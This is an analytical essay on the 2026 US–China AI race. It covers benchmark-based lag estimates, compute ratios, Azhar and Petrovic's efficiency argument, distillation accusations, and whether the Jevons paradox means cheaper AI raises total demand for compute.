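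Kimi K3's two results for July differ because the indexes emphasize different skills. scaling01 points out that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is very good at coding. K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test that counts toward Epoch's index.

Most measures show the lead shrinking between spring and summer 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's figure for the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. Britain's AI Security Institute compared open-weight models with closed ones on 70 narrow tests of hacking skill and found that the open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026).

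The American lead then grew again in the autumn. Artificial Analysis introduced a new index on October 27 that gives more weight to tests with unpublished questions or answers and to long agent tasks. On one test of independent research, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 13%. In January, the best Chinese model was only 4 points behind on the old index, and the harder tests account for some of the increase since then. They don't account for the large rise from 12 points to 18 in about six weeks, because both leads were measured on the new index. The best American score rose from 58 to 65 in that time and the best Chinese score from 46 to 47, even though Zhipu and MiniMax had both just released new models.

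When progress speeds up, the difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months and 8 points on Epoch's index since January 2026. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, the frontier would take about seven months to gain 8 points, so it must have been moving faster than usual.

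### How far apart the two groups are in compute

American AI companies had about three times as much deployed computing capacity as Chinese ones in 2023 and nearly eight times as much by early 2026, according to Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter Exponential View. A White House report cited in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts the US share of the world's compute at 74%. The gap between the largest sites is even wider. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

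Comparing individual labs gives the largest ratios. Huxiu reports an estimate by the Center for Technology & Statecraft that OpenAI and Anthropic will each control the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips by the end of 2026. That is five times as many as ByteDance's Seed team would have and at least 36 times as many as DeepSeek, which would have at most about 50,000.

Individual training runs followed a different pattern in 2025. These are Epoch AI's estimates, several of which it labels speculative:

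| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

The largest American training run was 87 times the size of the largest Chinese one early in the year and 33 times by the autumn, while the ratio of total capacity rose. The two ratios can move in opposite directions because labs also use their chips for experiments and serving users. The largest run also doesn't always produce the best model. For example, Grok 4 took more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored lower.

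### Do Chinese labs get four to seven times more from their compute?

Azhar and Petrovic made their estimate after a week of visits to 14 Chinese AI and robotics labs, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance. They published it in May 2026, and an authorized translation, slightly abridged, appeared as Huxiu's *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026). Their argument runs as follows:

1. At the end of 2025, Chinese labs had about an eighth of American capacity, roughly what the United States had two years earlier.
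2. If half of that capacity serves users, the half left for training matches what American labs had in mid-2023.
3. If a model's ability depends only on compute, and training efficiency stays constant, Chinese models should be at least two years behind.
4. The real lag is six to eight months, so Chinese labs must be getting four to seven times more from each unit of compute than scaling trends predict.

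Azhar and Petrovic may have calculated the last figure differently, but their other numbers lead to the same range. Eightfold growth in two years is about 2.83x a year. If Chinese labs are two years behind in compute and eight months behind in models, efficiency has to make up for 16 months of growth:

2.83^(16/12) ≈ 4.0

If they are two and a half years behind in training compute, it has to make up for 22 months, which gives 6.7.

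The third step is the weakest because training efficiency has not stayed constant anywhere. A lab that had mid-2023 American compute in late 2025 also had two and a half more years of algorithmic progress, much of it public. If algorithms improve by 2.8x a year, as RAND estimates, effective compute at the frontier grows by 2.83 × 2.8 ≈ 7.9x a year. A lab with an eighth of the compute and equally good methods would then be about 12 months behind. Eight months of frontier growth is a factor of 4.0, so the efficiency advantage left to explain is 8 ÷ 4.0 = 2.0x, or 3.4x with the larger training gap. If algorithms instead improve by 4x a year, Amodei's figure, these advantages fall to 1.6x and 2.7x. Much of the original four-to-seven-fold gain is therefore progress that American labs made too.

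The second step subtracts the compute used to serve users, but only on the Chinese side. Heim and Huang say that American AI companies also spend most of their compute on running finished models. If both sides reserve the same share for training, the ratio stays at eight and the lower estimates are right. The figure of one half is also a guess. Azhar and Petrovic support it with an estimate that Chinese services process 9,000 trillion tokens a month, more than twice the Western total of 4,000 trillion. Their translator notes that the official Chinese count was about 140 trillion a day, or roughly 4,200 trillion a month, which would make the two totals about equal.

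Another correction raises the estimate. Five companies dominate American training compute, while a larger number of Chinese labs share a much smaller pool, so DeepSeek has far less than an eighth of OpenAI's compute. If OpenAI has 36 times as much, the calculation that gave 2.0x gives about 9x. This assumes that both labs put the same share of their chips into the models being compared, which outsiders cannot check. Chinese labs probably get more from each chip, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on whose compute the estimate counts.

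Azhar and Petrovic also point to prices, noting that Claude Opus 4.6 cost 11 times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro for input and 28 times as much for output. The V4-Pro prices they used were a quarter of those CAISI recorded on May 1. With CAISI's prices, the factors would be about three and seven. In any case, a low price is evidence about serving costs and profit margins, not about the compute needed to train a good model.

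### Distillation

A lab can also catch up by distillation, training its model on a stronger model's outputs. On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of doing this since 2024. As Osmonbekov reports, the agencies alleged that the companies had bought American subscriptions in bulk and extracted "capabilities worth billions". They also claimed that this had let DeepSeek understate its training cost, which it put at $5.6 million. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless and credited scientific self-reliance. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, gave a different explanation. He said Chinese labs had found a way to compute attention with much less computing power because they had less of it available.

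Both explanations can be true, because distillation and efficient attention do different things. Distillation, or training on another model's answers, raises the ability that a lab gets from each FLOP, since someone else has already spent compute on part of what the model learns. Gains from distillation therefore show up as gains in efficiency in any estimate that divides ability by compute, including Azhar and Petrovic's. But distillation doesn't change how many FLOP a training run takes or how large the KV cache is, and outsiders can check the cache size from the published weights.

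Distillation could also keep the lag steady however large the compute ratio becomes. A lab needs time to collect answers from released American models and train on them, and that time depends only partly on how many chips the lab has. If Chinese labs kept up mainly this way, a steady lag would be very weak evidence about who gains from shared efficiency methods.

The size of the effect is unknown. ABC News' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026) reports that in July the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using "covert" methods to build Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable, but didn't say these were necessarily illegal. Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3, so Moonshot could have used its answers in the last stages of training, but could hardly have used them to pre-train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Older Claude models had been available for much longer.

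The Decoder interprets K3's uneven abilities as support for the accusation. British and American government testers found that K3 was well below the newest frontier models in hacking, although it did very well in many coding tests. Copying another model's answers might produce this pattern, but so might a developer caring less about hacking. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, none of which tested hacking.

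scaling01 tried to date large-scale distillation by looking for a sudden acceleration, and found that Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. The blogger doesn't consider this a very good estimate. Followers may move faster simply because the leaders have already shown what works, and the index tests skills that are easy to train for.

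### What the scores and chip counts leave out

Training aimed at public benchmarks can make a gap look smaller than it is. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4-Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI estimated the lag at eight months. On SWE-bench Verified, a public software test, V4-Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in other languages, they scored 44% and 78%. Some of that difference may arise because PortBench is a harder kind of task, and American labs can train for public tests too. Still, CAISI found the same pattern in GLM-5.2, which scored 75% on the public test and 42% on PortBench.

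Hidden chips would make Chinese labs look more efficient than they are. Azhar and Petrovic say that data centers in Malaysia and Singapore strengthen China's computing capacity, but smuggled chips and rentals through undisclosed companies are hard to count. If Chinese labs had 50% more compute than the estimate, the American compute advantage would be 5.3x instead of 8x, and the 2.0x efficiency advantage calculated above would fall to 1.3x.

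American labs also have unreleased models, so the public gap is an underestimate. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. scaling01 estimates its score on Epoch's index at 161, well above the 155.5 estimated for Kimi K3, which came out almost five months later. The backward-looking lag ignores this difference because it depends only on when American models passed K3's level. A forward-looking lag measures how long Chinese models will take to reach the American level. Extending the trend, scaling01 expects Chinese models to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

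### Keeping up, or a lead that would have been smaller?

Until the autumn of 2026, the evidence favored the view that shared efficiency methods help restricted labs keep up. The calculation that gives a 12-month lag for an eightfold compute gap gives only about six months for the threefold gap of 2023, so the lag should have doubled. But Epoch AI's average for the whole period was seven months, and most estimates for mid-2026 were between four and eight. Something offset the growing difference in compute, and the methods that Chinese labs share with each other are a good candidate. Azhar and Petrovic describe how MLA spread from DeepSeek to Moonshot, Zhipu and Ant within about a year. Each lab ran only some of the experiments and used the results of all of them. Distillation is another candidate, and public data don't show how much each contributed.

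This is consistent with the other view, that American labs would have a smaller lead if they had not adopted the same methods. Effective compute grows by 7.9x a year, so a method that doubles efficiency is equivalent to four months of growth. If Chinese labs had used such a method while American labs lacked it, an eight-month American lead would have shrunk to four months. That applies only to methods for which American labs had no equivalent, and adopting one would have restored their earlier lead rather than extended it.

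The growing gap at the end of 2026 fits the claim that compute-rich labs gain more, but it has other plausible causes. Huxiu attributes much of it to AI systems that do research. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's model development tasks in February and 26% in August. At OpenAI, AI agents did half a working day of work per researcher each day in May and 5.7 working days in October. These agents need a lot of inference, so a lab with 36 times as many chips can run far more of them. Attention methods that use less compute would let every lab run more agents on the same chips. If more agents speed up research, the richer lab could gain more from that saving than from reducing the compute needed for training. But nobody has measured how much of the autumn's progress came from agents or what kind of attention they used.

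## What is the Jevons argument that followed the January 2025 sell-off?

If a new attention method halves the compute an agent needs, a lab can run twice as many agents on its chips, or the same number on half the chips. Investors who sold chip stocks in January 2025 feared that labs would need fewer chips. The best-known reply borrowed an argument that the English economist William Stanley Jevons made about coal in 1865. He argued that when people can use a resource more efficiently, they find so many new uses for it that they end up consuming more.

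### The fall of January 27

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on January 20, 2025. According to *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* (Ball, 2025), R1 matched or nearly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of science, mathematics and programming, and cost 27 times less to use. By January 26, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded on Apple's App Store. The next day, Nvidia's shares closed at $118.51, 17% below Friday's $142.62 (Athrappully, 2025).

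Reuters put Nvidia's one-day loss in market value at $593 billion (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*). Bloomberg put it at $589 billion, in a report printed by The Edge Singapore. The two agencies probably used slightly different share counts. Either figure is more than twice the previous one-day record for any company, about $279 billion, which Nvidia had also set. The often-cited figure of more than $600 billion is slightly too high.

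The table combines closing figures from Dawn with others from Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, a paper by an economist at Italy's central bank:

| Company or index | Main link to AI | Change on January 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Marvell | Data-center chips | −19.1% |
| Broadcom | Data-center chips | −17.4% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −17.0% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | Chip companies | −9.2% |
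| SoftBank | Technology investments | −8.3% |
| ASML | Chipmaking machines | −7% |
| Alphabet | AI models, cloud computing | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing, stake in OpenAI | −2.1% |
| S&P 500 | Large US companies in general | −1.5% |
| Amazon | Cloud computing | +0.2% |
| Meta | AI models | +1.9% |

Chip, power and infrastructure companies with a stake in AI together lost more than $1 trillion, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025).

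According to Taboga, investors reasoned that if a developer could train and serve a leading model for a small fraction of the cost analysts had assumed, then the analysts' forecasts of chip sales were too high. Vey-Sern Ling of the bank Union Bancaire Privée told Fortune (2025) that cheaper models could "derail the investment case for the entire AI supply chain". The pattern of losses fits this explanation, since shares in companies that sell chips fell most, while Amazon and Meta, which buy them in huge numbers, rose slightly. The timing is harder to explain, because DeepSeek had published V3's training cost a month earlier and hardly any investors reacted until R1 made the company famous.

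Event studies try to isolate the effect of such news by comparing each share's return with its normal return. *Silicon Disruption*, a 2025 study from New York University, found a significant negative reaction in US semiconductor stocks. Yue Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, looked at companies that might use AI. Those with high exposure to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to those with low exposure, and the effect was stronger among companies short of finance. Investors seem to have judged the news bad for companies that sell compute and good for those that would eventually use it.

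Taboga makes no such adjustment and warns against reading his figures as causal, because companies were also reporting earnings that week. He compares the sell-off with the market's reaction in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 at prices close to those of leading American models. The S&P 500 again fell 1.5%, but Nvidia fell only 4.6%. The heaviest losses were at rival Chinese labs, with Zhipu down 35.1%. Nvidia's much larger fall in 2025 was therefore probably a reaction to DeepSeek's low costs and not just to a strong Chinese model, although the July figures also reflect a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

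Nvidia traded above $143 on February 18, about three weeks after the sell-off (The Japan Times, 2025). Large technology companies had kept their spending plans, and xAI had just presented Grok 3. The shares fell to about $94 in April amid new trade restrictions, then closed at a record $154.31 in June, according to Quartz's *Nvidia stock hits a record*. The recovery shows that investors had regained confidence in Nvidia's profits, but it is poor evidence about total compute because those profits also depend on Nvidia's prices and competitors.

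### What Jevons argued about coal

In a post dated January 27, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that AI would become "a commodity we just can't get enough of". Fortune (2025) reported that Bank of America analysts made the same argument the next day. So did Morgan Stanley analysts and the economist Nouriel Roubini, who expected DeepSeek's advance to "massively increase demand for AI compute", according to Axios' *The paradox at the heart of the AI debate* (2025).

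Roubini's claim is stronger than Nadella's, which was about the use of AI. If a method cuts the compute per answer to a quarter of what it was and people ask for three times as many answers, the use of AI triples but total compute falls by 25%.

William Stanley Jevons published his book in 1865, when many people in Britain worried that the country's coal would run out and hoped that better engines and furnaces would make it last. Jevons, in *The Coal Question*, called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to think that using fuel economically meant using less of it. He used blast furnaces to explain why:

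1. A better furnace makes the same amount of iron with less coal, so profits in the iron trade rise.
2. The profits attract new capital, and the price of iron falls.
3. Customers buy more iron, and ironmasters build more furnaces.
4. The additional furnaces eventually burn more coal than the better design saves.

Even if greater efficiency didn't increase coal use within one industry, Jevons expected that industry's growth to increase it in others. In Scotland, he reported, ironmasters had cut the coal needed per ton of iron to less than a third of its earlier level, and their total coal consumption had then risen tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. Cheaper iron surely caused part of that growth, but Britain was also industrializing and its population was rising, so comparing coal use before and after overstates the effect of efficiency.

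Jevons's paradox was a claim about industry, where cheap power made new kinds of work profitable. For example, he wrote of an early steam engine that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Mine owners began to use steam pumps widely only after engineers had made them more efficient. Jevons did not apply the argument to household fires, which burned about a third of the coal, and he thought that most of what families saved would stay in the ground for later generations.

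In a less famous passage, Jevons pointed out that Britain's competitors could use the same inventions, and often adopted them faster, so better engines could not protect Britain once its coal became expensive. This applies to labs that publish their methods, such as Lab P in the two-lab example, which was in the same position once Lab R had adopted its method.

### Partial rebound and the Jevons paradox

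Suppose a new car needs half as much fuel per mile. A driver who used 100 liters a month should now use 50. If the driver travels 10% farther because each mile is cheaper, the car uses 55 liters, so 5 of the expected 50 liters of savings are lost, a rebound of 10%. The Jevons paradox occurs only when the rebound exceeds 100%, which here means that the driver more than doubles the distance and uses more than 100 liters.

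The extra driving is a direct rebound. Economists also count indirect and economy-wide rebounds, as *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work. An indirect rebound occurs if the driver uses the savings to buy a flight, and an economy-wide one if cheaper transport helps whole industries grow. Jevons relied heavily on the growth of other industries, which is the hardest part of the rebound to measure.

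Most economists who have studied modern energy markets find fairly small rebounds in energy use, according to NPR's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025). Efficient cars and appliances still reduce consumption overall. A minority of writers argue that these studies miss the wider effects. The journalist David Owen pointed out that as refrigerators became more efficient, Americans bought second ones, hotels put them in every room and gas stations filled with chilled shelves. Another journalist, Tim Harford, replied that British energy use per person had fallen by a third in his lifetime. That isn't conclusive either, because Britain also lost much of its heavy industry.

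Irrigation supports Nadella's argument better, because more efficient irrigation has often increased total water use. Rebounds differ between markets, so we cannot use the energy studies to predict how people will respond to cheaper AI.

### How strongly must demand respond?

Let *Q* be the number of tasks people pay AI to do and *p* the price per task. If demand has a constant price elasticity *e*, and *A* stands for everything else that affects demand, then

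*Q* = *A* × *p*^(−*e*)

Suppose a method cuts the compute per task by a factor *k*, and providers cut the price by the same factor. The number of tasks then rises by a factor of *k*^*e*, while each task needs 1/*k* as much compute. Total compute therefore changes by

*k*^*e* ÷ *k* = *k*^(*e* − 1)

For a method that cuts compute per task to a quarter (*k* = 4), this gives:

| Elasticity | Number of tasks | Total compute | Rebound |
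|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0x | 0.25x | 0% |
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 0.38x | 17% |
| 0.7 | 2.6x | 0.66x | 55% |
| 1 | 4.0x | 1.0x | 100% |
| 1.5 | 8.0x | 2.0x | 233% |

Total compute rises if demand is elastic (an elasticity above 1) and falls if it is inelastic (below 1), however large the saving. In this model, spending on AI changes by the same factor as total compute. One can also check for a Jevons paradox without knowing the elasticity. In the notation of *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026), if efficiency cuts the resource needed per task by a fraction η, the number of tasks must grow by more than η ÷ (1 − η) for total resource use to rise. A 75% saving requires more than 300% growth.

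Researchers who model AI demand disagree on whether its price elasticity is above or below one. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) predicts that demand for inference will be elastic, because lower prices make new applications worthwhile. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) assumes an elasticity between 0.2 and 0.7, partly because compute is a small share of what AI services are worth to their users. At those elasticities, a fourfold efficiency gain would cut total compute to between 33% and 66% of its former level.

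The formula also assumes that providers pass the whole saving on to customers. If compute per task falls to a quarter but providers only halve their prices, an elasticity of 1.5 gives 2.8 times as many tasks and only 0.71 times as much total compute. Total compute can also fall when compute is only part of the price. If it makes up half, a fourfold saving lowers the price by just 37.5%, and total compute falls by about half even though demand is elastic.

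If every chip is busy and factories can't make more for a year, total compute stays fixed while the same chips do four times as many tasks. With an elasticity of 1.5, providers have to make each task about 2.5 times cheaper to sell them all, and each chip then earns 1.6 times as much as before. With an elasticity of 0.7, the price has to fall by a factor of 7.2, and each chip earns only 0.55 times as much. An elasticity of 1 is again the dividing line, above which existing chips gain value and below which they lose it. Nvidia's shareholders therefore had reason to care about elasticity even before any customer changed an order.

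The shortage lasts longer for restricted labs. Taboga reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its serving capacity. If demand is elastic, most of the growth in compute will happen at labs that can buy more chips.

Finally, elasticity may change as prices fall. Suppose it is 1.5 for the first fourfold saving and 0.5 for the next. Total compute would double and then halve, returning to its original level.

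### Why training is different

A lab that can serve answers for less may serve more of them. But it has no use for repeating the same training run, so when training gets cheaper, it can either train the planned model for less or spend the saving on a better one.

A simple model shows when the lab will use more compute. Suppose it chooses the amount that maximizes the value of the model minus the cost of training. A new method then makes training four times as efficient. The best amount of compute depends on how the model's value grows with effective compute:

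| How value grows | Best amount of physical compute after the method |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the square root of effective compute | 4x |
| By a fixed amount for every tenfold increase | 1x |
| In proportion to the fall in loss, with a scaling exponent of 0.15 | 0.83x |

In the middle case, the lab gets a better model at no extra cost, but the next dollar of compute adds as much value as it did before, so the lab has no reason to change its budget. Compute rises only if value grows faster than it does in this case.

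Amodei claims that efficiency gains usually lead companies to spend more on training, because intelligence is so valuable, and that the savings go into smarter models, "limited only by the company's financial resources". However, in his coding example, every tenfold increase in cost adds the same number of points. If every point is worth the same, efficiency gains leave spending unchanged. Spending rises only if the later points are worth more. Amodei suggests that a further tenfold increase may be like the difference between an undergraduate and a PhD student, which is a reason to think they are. A model that can finish a whole project may indeed be worth far more than one that gets most of the way.

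His prediction that labs would keep to their planned budgets is a weaker claim, since it implies a rebound of exactly 100%, with no change in chip sales. It would still justify his view that Nvidia's fall was "baffling". He also had a reason that doesn't involve rebound. If V3 was on the usual trend of falling costs, there was no reason to change a forecast that already included that trend.

### Barnett's argument for higher spending

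Matthew Barnett made the most detailed case in an early 2025 essay for Epoch AI. He agreed with Nadella's conclusion but thought the Jevons paradox was a misleading way to reach it, because rebounds in energy use are usually partial and because AI may not behave like energy.

Barnett's argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily people replace other goods with AI when AI becomes cheaper. If σ is constant and AI becomes *k* times cheaper, spending on AI relative to everything else is multiplied by *k*^(σ − 1), so AI's share of spending rises if σ is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. The formula has the same form as the one for total compute, and σ is nearly equal to *e* as long as AI is a tiny part of the economy.

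Barnett expects two effects to increase spending. The first is a performance effect that goes further than RAND's. In his version, better algorithms make large training runs more profitable, so developers will want larger budgets. The second is a substitution effect, in which cheaper and better AI services replace other inputs, above all human labor. Barnett expects MLA, shared experts and DeepSeek's load balancing to keep improving performance in the largest runs, and so to encourage labs to scale up. This is doubtful for MLA, which saves little in training.

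Barnett acknowledges that the historical record only partly supports his argument. Between 1945 and 2006, the cost of computing fell by a factor of more than a trillion. American spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, as expected if σ is above 1. After the dot-com crash, the share declined even though computing kept getting cheaper, and by early 2025 spending on all computing hardware was about 0.6% of GDP. Barnett attributes the decline to saturation, since someone who already has a phone gains little from a second one.

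He points out that until 2000, decades of data would have seemed to guarantee that the share would keep rising. The same caution applies to his evidence from AI. The compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen about threefold each year, while spending on AI compute has grown more than a thousandfold. This shows that better algorithms don't always reduce spending, but not that they caused the increase. With worse algorithms, labs might have raised their budgets even more, or much less.

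Barnett thinks demand for AI can avoid leveling off as demand for phones did, if AI can do most of the work people do. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, so if companies spent as much on AI compute as they now spend on labor, hardware's share of GDP would grow a hundredfold. If AI had stalled at the level of early 2025 chatbots, he would have expected spending on compute to fall once everyone had one. AI has since advanced well past that level, and the coding agents now in wide use are an early form of the digital workers he described.

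### Objections

The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) calls it "at best, questionable" that demand for AI will grow as much as the paradox requires. In American farming, for example, demand did not keep up with productivity, because tractors and other machines let farmers produce far more food but people could eat only so much more. Farming's share of the workforce fell from 40% in about 1900 to less than 2%, according to NPR.

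*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) replies that reasoning models have no natural saturation point, since they can always use more compute for longer chains of thought or deeper searches. This is true only while the extra compute improves the answer enough for someone to pay for it. A person who already gets a correct answer to a simple question won't pay for a longer one. Harder problems leave more room for extra compute to improve the answer. Jevons similarly thought that each use of coal, such as railways, would eventually reach a limit, but that people would keep finding new uses.

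Labs may also run out of money or electricity before demand is satisfied. Amodei's claim allows for labs running out of money, and Barnett's forecast assumes that investors will continue to pay for larger clusters. A falling stock market could make that funding harder to raise. These limits restrict how much total compute can grow, but they don't give labs a reason to use less. A lab that wants more compute than it can get will use an efficiency gain to do more with all its chips.

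Many of those who made the argument also stood to gain from it. Microsoft rents out computing power and had invested heavily in OpenAI. Nvidia sells the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2025 that they had misjudged DeepSeek (Nolan, 2025, *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff*). Both companies had an obvious reason to reassure shareholders, so their executives' statements are weak evidence about future demand, even if the economics is sound. The Kent Clark Center adds that the share prices of large technology companies partly assume near-monopoly profits from AI. If DeepSeek makes the market more competitive, those profits could shrink even while total compute grows.

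## Has cheaper AI raised total demand for compute?

The largest American cloud companies have more than tripled their capital spending since 2024, while AI output of a given quality has become many times cheaper. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) called this combination "Classic Jevons Paradox". But over the same period, models improved greatly, people began to use them as agents, and lenders financed data centers on a very large scale. Any of these changes could have raised demand for compute even if AI had not become cheaper.

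### Dollars, chips and computing power

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. That is 84% more than a year earlier, and 84% of what they spent in the whole of 2024. Amounts and growth rates from CFO Dive and Fierce Network's *Cloud Q3 snapshot* allow a rough comparison over two years, in billions of dollars:

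| Company | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 23 | 36 | 79 |
| Microsoft | 20 | 35 | about 45 |
| Google | 13 | 24 | 51 |
| Meta | 9 | 19 | 35 |
| Total | 65 | 114 | 210 |

Amazon's 2026 figure includes finance leases and its 2024 figure may not, so its growth may be slightly lower than it looks. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in all of 2026.

Not all of this money buys AI chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) estimated that about three quarters of the 2026 spending by these four and Oracle would go to AI infrastructure. Google put 35% of its technical investment in the latest quarter into data centers and the rest into servers and network equipment. Some of the money also covers higher component prices rather than additional chips. Microsoft attributed some $25 billion of the roughly $190 billion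 it planned to invest in 2026 to these higher prices, according to Stocktwits' *Microsoft, Meta And Google Just Silenced AI Spending Critics*.

Computing power has nevertheless grown faster than spending, because newer chips do more work per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Chip counts understate this growth. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the combined computing power of the chips it shipped doubled.

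Estimates of how fast computing power is growing depend on the measure used. Epoch AI found that capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for running agents, a measure that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so the cloud companies have already counted much of the equipment that the two labs pay for. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI spent $16 billion on compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. OpenAI's data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier, and had about four times the computing power.

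### Tokens and prices

Traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models, grew from roughly 10 trillion tokens a year to more than 100 trillion, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025). For the whole market, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Emberson and Sevilla, 2026) models how many tokens the world's chips could serve. Emberson and Sevilla estimated that supply grows three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which warns that the two are difficult to compare directly.

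The number of tokens can rise tenfold without a tenfold rise in compute, because a small model needs far less computation per token than a large one, and a token that an agent rereads from its cache needs hardly any.

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen steeply. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. Epoch AI estimates that prices fall by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. But customers moved to better models as old ones became cheaper, and the average price they paid per token didn't fall much. On OpenRouter in 2025, it stayed near $1 per million input tokens and moved between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens, before any discounts for cached input.

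Hourly rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, although older chips normally lose value as faster ones come out. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, almost as much as OpenAI had spent on all its compute in 2025. Suppliers were adding chips very quickly, so demand must have grown even faster for prices to rise. Companies therefore weren't buying more compute simply because chips had become cheaper, but several other explanations remain.

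### What else raised demand

Better models are the most obvious alternative explanation for the growth in demand. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, months before that summer's price cuts. Epoch AI reports especially fast growth in coding and agent work in this period. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI's annualized revenue also tripled in a year, from $13 billion to over $40 billion.

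New models have rarely caused sudden jumps in total use. Demirer and colleagues compared OpenRouter's traffic with the dates of major releases and found that traffic almost never departed from its trend, except after the release of xAI's Grok Code Fast 1. Customers of Anthropic's Sonnet models mostly moved from an older Sonnet to a newer one. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* notes that Claude Opus 4.5 drew little of its demand from users of Google's Gemini. Companies may need months to find uses for a better model, though, in which case comparing traffic with release dates would miss much of its effect.

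Spending on compute also depended on access to money. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project, much of it arranged before revenue rose sharply. OpenAI plans to spend more on compute in 2026 than it would earn in a year at its August rate. The four cloud companies have used up most of their spare cash. Their combined free cash flow fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier, and Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than they generated in the latest quarter. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the chance to expand "a once in a lifetime opportunity". Companies that think this way buy chips for customers they expect to have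 later, so their spending partly reflects optimism about future demand.

Efficiency can also raise demand through these other causes. A lab might halve the compute it needs per token and use the saving to serve a model twice as large at the old price. The better model would attract more customers, and an economist who looks only at prices would attribute the whole increase to quality rather than efficiency.

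To isolate the effect of price, a provider could offer a random half of its customers the same model at a lower price for a year or two, then compare the chip-hours the two groups use. The provider would also need to know how much of the extra use had moved from rivals, because that use would not add to total demand. This experiment would not measure the effect on training. Testing that would require two labs with the same funding and prospects, only one of which had the more efficient method.

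### Three estimates from one marketplace

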